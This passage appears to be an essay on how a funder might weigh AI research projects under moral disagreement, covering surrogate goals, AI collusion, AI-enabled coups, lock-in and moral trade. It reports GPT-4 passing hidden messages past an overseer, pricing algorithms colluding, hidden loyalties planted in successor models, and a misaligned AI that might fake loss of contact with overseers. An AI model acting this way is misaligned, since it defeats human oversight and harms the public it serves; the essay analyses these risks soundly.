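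The researchers tried several methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another divided the work into three separate conversations, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. They also trained GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat the same way. Training matched the responses most closely, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse.

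A surrogate goal should not change how a model behaves when money might burn but nobody is making a threat, so the tests also covered 1,216 such situations. In these, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. It was therefore the best method overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

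The results are encouraging evidence that developers can install a surrogate goal, but they are less informative about whether it would prevent harm. The models could only give in or refuse, and no second AI chose which threats to make. The researchers also found a more basic problem that a surrogate goal can't fix. Before they changed the instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones.

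### Cooperation against outsiders

A safe Pareto improvement protects the parties to a bargain, but not necessarily anyone else. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, so the talks fail and one of them triggers a doomsday device. With a safe Pareto improvement, both instead attempt a takeover without the device. This is better for both systems and for anyone the device would have killed, but it may still be bad for the people they are taking over from.

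Skill at cooperation can also help AI systems cooperate against people. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% on average in markets with any competition, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. In another study they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. This matters for safety because many plans for controlling AI use one system to check another. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem.

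The funder has already allowed for some risk that bargaining research would help AI systems conspire. Given her scores, the research would be harmful on the upside-focused view only if that risk exceeded 75%. But someone who thinks rivalry between AI systems is humanity's main protection could reasonably put the risk that high. A misaligned system may expose another's plot if the two distrust each other, but it has no reason to if they can make a binding deal to share the proceeds.

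She can reduce this risk by being selective. Research on commitment and secret disclosure can help conspirators as well as peacemakers, but surrogate goals are of little use to companies fixing prices, because those companies don't need to threaten each other with disaster. Training that avoids spite is probably safer still. A spiteful AI might be more willing to betray an accomplice, but it would be dangerous to rely on it as an informant.

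One proposal is for two AI systems to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. Both systems, and any humans they serve, would be better off. But people who give great weight to digital minds would object if the simulation included soldiers detailed enough to suffer, because it would harm victims who had no part in the agreement. To avoid this, the systems would need a much cruder simulation, or a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as the war would.

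### Extortion and unjust peace

DiGiovanni considers it an advantage that safe improvements can leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. Alice has no reason to oppose Bob's surrogate goal, because she still gets what she wants as often as before. The lawyer might object that Alice shouldn't get anything by extortion. Bob could instead commit his agent to never giving in. If Alice believed this, she would have nothing to gain by threatening him. But if she didn't believe it, or had made her own commitment first, she would carry out the original threat.

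Suppose Bob receives ten threats a year. He gives in to five, at $1,000 each, and suffers $2,000 of damage from each of the other five, so he loses $15,000. With a perfect surrogate goal, he would lose only the $5,000 he pays out. If the number of threats then tripled and he still gave in to half of them, he would lose $15,000, the same as without the surrogate goal.

In theory, the number of threats shouldn't change, because carrying out the surrogate threat is as unappealing to the threatener as carrying out the original. In practice, the two may be hard to match. Spreading false rumours about a restaurant is illegal in many places, and some people would be ashamed to do it. Burning one's own money carries much less risk of a lawsuit and harms nobody else. A surrogate goal could therefore attract extortionists whom the law or their consciences had held back. The suffering-focused friend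 might accept that, since she cares mainly about what happens when threats fail. The lawyer might not, especially if the people who paid were not the people the surrogate goal protected.

Peace can also preserve a bad arrangement. Two empires that avoid war may go on oppressing their subjects or fill new planets with factory farms, and neither the subjects nor the animals take part in the negotiations. People who care about them need a separate reason to expect peace to help, such as the chance that a rich and secure society will become kinder.

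Even the suffering-focused score of 100 depends on what a conflict would be like. Suppose the friend scores a peaceful future at −10 and an empty one at zero. If an AI war had an 80% chance of leaving nothing that could suffer, peace would be better only if the remaining 20% of outcomes averaged worse than −50. That could easily be true if those outcomes included threats to create suffering on purpose, but it is less likely if the war would only destroy things. The funder can avoid most of this doubt by paying for work that reduces the suffering caused when threats fail, instead of work that prevents every kind of war.

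### Would AI systems cooperate anyway?

If conflict is wasteful, clever AI systems have a strong reason to find these solutions themselves, and DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use safe improvements by default. If 90% would do so without help, and research persuaded a tenth of the rest, the research would change the outcome in only 1% of cases. A grant with so small an effect could still be worthwhile if the conflicts were terrible enough, but it would be close to worthless for somebody who expected them to be rare or mild.

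DiGiovanni argues for acting early because people or AI systems might rule out the solution by mistake before anyone recognises its value. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, and the conflict could get much worse. He suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt surrogate goals when it cannot reach any humans. He also wants to test whether current models recommend rash commitments, and to prepare AI assistants to take over more of the research. So far, he has found them mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

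DiGiovanni calls safe improvements "unusually robust", and he also argues that nobody can tell whether any project does more good than harm overall. These claims are compatible because the guarantee covers what the parties to a bargain receive, not everything that follows from a grant to study bargaining. He warns that attempts to keep safe improvements available could have large and harmful side effects, such as delaying commitments that would have supported those improvements.

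The exception for surrogate goals might have such a side effect. DiGiovanni thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. But relaxing a rule when an AI can't reach its overseers gives a misaligned AI a reason to lose contact with them, or to pretend that it has. A developer who feared takeover more than war might reasonably keep the strict rule, and the funder's two favourite projects would then compete directly.

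## Preventing entrenched power and keeping moral options open

The funder still has to judge three kinds of work: preventing entrenched power, protecting moral reflection, and AI welfare. All three overlap with a list in Tobias Baumann's *Common ground for longtermists* (2020). Longtermists give great weight to improving the long-term future. Baumann argues that those who hope for a flourishing future and those who mainly fear suffering both want things to go better if civilisation survives. He suggests four shared priorities: spreading better values, encouraging compromise instead of conflict, thinking carefully before adopting powerful technologies, and improving politics.

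He doesn't claim that work on these priorities would succeed. He says it is unclear how tractable political reform is, and he sets aside whether moral advocacy works. He also wrote the list for longtermists, so it doesn't reflect the view of the funder's doctor, who cares about people alive today.

Spreading better values is probably the most divisive item. Baumann uses "better values" to mean impartial altruism, concern for all sentient beings and concern for future generations, and he concedes that these views are uncommon in wider society. A mother who thinks she owes more to her own children than to strangers would see a successful campaign for impartiality as a loss.

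### Seizing power with AI

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. This could happen even if nobody planned it from the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government in a hurry buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

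The head of an AI company could act more secretly. Once obedient AI systems had replaced most of his staff, he could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually an army would buy some of these systems. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They might not need many robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

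Such a ruler could be very hard to remove. He could replace even his closest allies with machines and leave AI systems pursuing his goals long after his death. If he ruled the country that led the world in AI, he might come to control the others too. Baumann observes that past totalitarian regimes were temporary and local, but thinks a stable global dictatorship may become possible.

Most of the funder's friends would dread this, but for different reasons. The upside-focused friend thinks one person's values are unlikely to produce anything close to the best future. The suffering-focused friend fears a sadist whom nobody could restrain. The doctor worries about atrocities against people alive today, and the lawyer thinks nobody has the right to rule this way, even kindly.

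Alignment wouldn't solve the problem of AI-enabled coups, since an AI could be perfectly aligned with the person staging one. Coups would still matter if alignment failed. A comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to control it. Work against coups may therefore also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

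### Those who would welcome lock-in

Some people might prefer a world in which their own values ruled forever. Suppose that, on some moral view, a world run by its supporters scores 100, a world run by their rivals scores 0, and a world of shared power scores 30. The supporters should want a struggle for total control if their chance of winning is above 30%, because the expected score of the struggle is then higher than 30. If five evenly matched groups all score outcomes this way, each has a 20% chance of winning, so all five should prefer to share power.

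Forethought similarly argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who would end up in power. But the head of the leading AI company has a fairly good idea who would. If he puts his own chances at 60%, the argument fails for the person it is most important to persuade. Forethought's advice to build a broad consensus now is sensible partly because no winner is obvious yet.

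People without any personal ambition could be tempted too. The funder's sister cares most about animals and digital minds. Suppose she scores a kind dictator at 0, a cruel one at −30, and shared power at −25, because she expects the majority to build factory farms on other planets. By her own standards, she should then prefer a dictator to shared power if the dictator has more than a one-in-six chance of being kind.

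The best reply to her is that she can't trust her forecast. A man who needs her support will promise to be kind, and after AI has replaced everyone he depends on, he can break the promise without consequences. If only half of the apparently kind candidates were sincere, the chance of an apparently kind winner would have to be above one in three. Her score for shared power should also account for the chance that people will come to care more about animals, which a dictator could permanently prevent.

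Baumann is especially worried about totalitarian rule by leaders with malevolent personalities, and he thinks efforts to reduce malevolence are valuable from many perspectives. Almost everyone shares this aim, but people disagree about the methods. The lawyer might accept better protection for officials who report abuse but object to a compulsory personality test for candidates. An incumbent who controlled the test could also use it to disqualify rivals.

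### Time to reflect

When people don't know which moral view is right, an irreversible choice could commit their descendants to a mistake. Waiting has option value because it lets people choose later with better information. Baumann wants careful collective deliberation, rather than blind economic forces, to guide the future. His examples of technologies that call for caution include AI and, more tentatively, spacecraft and machines for settling space.

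Suppose humanity must choose between two ways of using space. The right one scores 100 and the wrong one scores 0, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing now scores 50 on average. Waiting lowers the score by 10 points, but after further reflection humanity picks the right one with probability r. Waiting scores 100r − 10 on average, which beats choosing now if r is above 60%.

Somebody could also exploit the delay. Let g be the chance that a faction takes control while everyone else is thinking, and imposes a future that scores −50. If r is 80%, waiting scores

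80(1 − g) − 50g − 10 = 70 − 130g.

This exceeds 50 only if g is below about 15%. Reflection is therefore worth much less without protection against seizures of power. The faction needn't use force. A company whose AI advised billions of people on moral questions could steer their conclusions while they believed they were thinking for themselves.

The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer and that reflection tends to find it, but two thoughtful people might reflect for a century and end up further apart. The upside-focused friend may be 80% sure that long reflection would vindicate her view, while the suffering-focused friend is 60% sure that it would vindicate hers. Both would support reflection, but the figures add up to 140%, so at least one friend is overconfident. They may stop agreeing on reflection once it becomes clear whose view is losing.

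A more modest case for reflection is that, with more time, people may find arrangements that suit them all even if their moral views never converge. Baumann gives the example of cultured meat, which would let people avoid animal suffering without changing what they eat. Someone who thinks animals have no moral importance could accept it because it would taste the same.

The doctor would object to any delay that led to deaths. The funder can meet most of his objection by supporting delay only for choices that are hard to reverse. That would exempt a new cancer drug, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular use of the galaxy. The sister would object that animals stay in cages while people deliberate. A believer who thinks God has already revealed the moral law may see open-ended reflection as an organised attempt to abandon it.

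Options can also disappear without anyone deciding to close them. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* considers a gradual loss of control in which no single change looks catastrophic. It recommends tracking how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It also recommends that policymakers consider a minimum human presence for matters such as democratic government and military action, and that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

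This kind of assessment is useful on almost any moral view, because it only measures whether people could change course. A permanent human quota is more contentious, because it could permanently exclude AI systems even if some eventually deserved a say in how society treated them.

### Concern for animals and digital minds

Lock-in gives the sister a reason to act early. If the first very capable AI systems treat animals as resources, that attitude could spread into new technologies and laws before anyone questions it. Concern for digital minds may also be easier to establish before large industries depend on ignoring those minds.

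However, AI welfare research has little value on views that leave these beings out. Suppose it scores 40 on the upside-focused view, because mistreating digital minds could spoil a great future, 80 on the suffering-focused view, and 5 on the present-people view. All three views then favor funding it over leaving the money unspent. But alignment scores 100 on the present-people view, so choosing AI welfare would produce a regret of 95 points on that view, compared with a largest regret of 40 for conflict reduction. The funder could justify a small share of the budget for AI welfare much more easily than a large one.

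The score of 5 allows for some indirect benefits. A test for distress in AI systems might also help researchers notice when a system is hiding its aims. But some welfare policies could do harm in the doctor's view. If the law limited how many copies of an AI a hospital could run, or required the hospital to give them time off, he would ask how many patients would die as a result.

Protecting digital minds could also make it easier to entrench power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if each was as efficient as a human brain. If AI systems gained the vote and one company could make a billion copies that shared its founder's opinions, the founder could legally win any election. Protecting AI systems from cruelty carries much less of this risk than giving them political rights, and people who care about AI welfare can support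 that protection without demanding political rights.

People who agree that animals matter can still disagree about what to do for them. Someone concerned with individual wild animals might want AI to help cure their diseases and rid them of parasites, while a conservationist might want it to leave nature alone. A grant that persuaded people to "care about animals" could help either side, so the funder would have to ask which kind of concern it would spread. Research into what different beings can feel is less divisive, because it could change the minds of both people who care too little about beings that can feel and people who care about programs that feel nothing.

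### Resilience and capable governments

General preparedness seems easier to agree on. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better off whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign army or a rogue AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and stopping their spread.

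Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve institutions exactly as they are. In medicine, for example, they agree with sceptics that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. They think the next question is how to make trials faster and more efficient. The doctor would like this approach because it offers him quicker cures without a race to build superintelligence.

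People with very different forecasts support similar measures. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together writers who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and others, including Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slower change. Some of them had attended a two-day workshop to look for strong near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. They all want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI shouldn't control critical systems and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

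This is good evidence that the measures hold up under disagreement about the pace of AI. It is weaker evidence that they hold up under moral disagreement, because the two groups differ mainly in their predictions, and neither asked whether humanity's survival would increase suffering.

Resilience also appeals to people who see AI as a contest between nations. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its leaders' long-term options open. Their strategy does not involve winning a race or slowing one.

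The main objection to resilience is that it protects whatever already exists. A society that can withstand any shock may also keep its factory farms, and a dictator who took it over would benefit from its resilience. If resilience means surviving catastrophes that would otherwise end civilisation, the doubts that people with suffering-focused views have about preventing extinction also apply to it.

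Capable governments raise similar worries. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the expertise to regulate very advanced AI if it arrives. They warn that a government that waits until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably act too late. Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach with industry self-regulation and with the precautionary principle, which would require developers to prove that their systems are safe.

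Their strategy assumes that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. Someone who doubted that would prefer the precautionary principle. Light regulation can also close off options, because a government can repeal a bad law but can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, also covers the risk of concentrating power in companies or government. Officials who can monitor every large data centre would be as useful to someone who had overthrown a lawful government as they were to that government.

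### When progress on one problem makes another worse

Mitre's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) describes five dangers from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Such AI could give one country a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, teach amateurs to build weapons of mass destruction, or escape human control. The race to build it could also start a war. Mitre stressed in a later talk that progress on one of these problems may undermine progress on others, according to a 2025 summary by SMA, an American defence research programme.

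Many conflicts of this kind are easy to imagine, and some of them affect the work on the funder's list.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Give many independent groups access to the best AI | A coup by whoever controls it | Amateurs building weapons |
| Merge all development into one national project | Careless racing between companies | A coup by whoever runs the project |
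| Monitor what people do with AI | Amateurs building weapons | Surveillance by a future dictator |
| Slow one country's leading projects | An AI escaping control | A less careful rival taking the lead |

Forethought recognises the second conflict and advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. The advice is reasonable, but people will disagree about when the exception applies.

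Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for aims that would survive such disagreements. They argue that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI systems to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Yuan (2026), introducing the paper to Chinese readers, highlights its claim that the American and Chinese governments, despite their differences, would both lose if they could no longer decide their own future.

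That is a promising basis for a treaty, since even governments that disapprove of each other can want to avoid being ruled by their rival or by a machine. But keeping two governments' options open doesn't necessarily keep humanity's moral options open. Both governments could remain fully independent while denying their own citizens any say and giving no consideration to animals.

### Agreeing on a goal and agreeing on a policy

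Nearly all the funder's friends want to prevent both coups and the misuse of AI to build weapons, but they could still disagree about how many companies should have the most powerful systems. Suppose that with n equally capable AI projects, the chance of a coup is 12% divided by n, and the chance of catastrophic misuse is 0.75% multiplied by n. The upside-focused friend considers the two equally bad. The suffering-focused friend thinks a permanent dictatorship would be four times as bad as catastrophic misuse, and the doctor thinks the reverse. The table shows the expected harm under each view, in percentage points weighted by how bad each outcome is.

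| Number of projects | Upside-focused | Suffering-focused | Present-people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.75 | 48.75 | 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 25.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 12 | 25.5 |

They agree on the goals and on every probability, but their ideal numbers of projects are four, eight and two. If they also disagreed about the probabilities, they could easily end up further apart.

Disagreement about which danger is most urgent could have a similar effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants work through an imaginary AI crisis that threatens American national or economic security. Two participants could both want to protect the country and still recommend opposite policies if one mainly feared a war with China and the other mainly feared falling behind China.

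All three friends in the table would welcome a move from one project to two. This suggests using intermediate aims, such as "no single group controls the best AI", as proxies for a better long-term future, which nobody can measure or agree on. Each friend can support such an aim for her own reasons, and the funder can check whether a grant has achieved it.

However, rival moral views may agree on a proxy only within a certain range. "More independent projects" suited everyone up to two projects, but going from two to four would make things worse on the doctor's view. The funder should therefore expect the broadest agreement on the first steps away from an extreme, and check that the views still agree before paying for more. People can also game a proxy. For example, a company that must pass an audit for secret loyalties has a reason to build systems that pass, whether or not they are loyal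 to the public. And someone who accepts the argument from cluelessness will doubt that anybody knows how an intermediate aim affects the distant future.

### Trading with people who disagree

The funder has another reason to prefer common ground, even if shared projects don't score highest. Other donors will respond to what she does. When she bargained between moral views over her own budget, she had to invent what would happen if the talks failed. If talks between separate donors fail, one side really can spend its money undoing the other's work.

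Suppose two groups of donors each make one large grant a year. Each group can fund either its favourite project, which is worth 10 points to that group and −4 to the other, or a shared project worth 6 points to both. Each group gets 10 − 4 = 6 points if both fund their favourites, and 6 + 6 = 12 points if both fund the shared project. Agreeing to fund the shared project is a moral trade, in which people with different values each do something they would not otherwise have chosen, and both do better by their own standards.

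In any single year, though, each group does better by funding its favourite, whatever the other does. If the other funds the shared project, for example, switching to the favourite raises a group's score from 12 to 16. Cooperation therefore depends on the chance of another round. If each group would stop cooperating for good after a betrayal, keeping the deal is worthwhile when that chance is at least 40%.

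Moral trade is fragile in AI because people who expect one group to gain permanent control soon will also expect few further rounds of trade, which gives them less reason to keep their agreements. Limits on concentrated power help by making it more likely that today's rivals will still need each other in ten years. It also helps to make agreements early and have both sides carry them out in small steps.

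Baumann thinks longtermists should emphasise what they share, partly because infighting is a common way for movements to fail. He doesn't want to discourage discussion of the remaining differences, and the funder shouldn't either. If her suffering-focused friend kept quiet about extinction to keep the peace, the others wouldn't know what to offer that friend.

Trade favours those who have something to offer. Chickens, future people and programs that don't exist yet have no money and can't retaliate, so an agreement between donors may ignore them completely. Two AI companies could agree to divide control of the future between themselves, which would benefit both companies but leave everyone else locked into the result. The funder can reduce this problem by giving her sister part of the budget to bargain with, and by refusing agreements that later generations couldn't undo.
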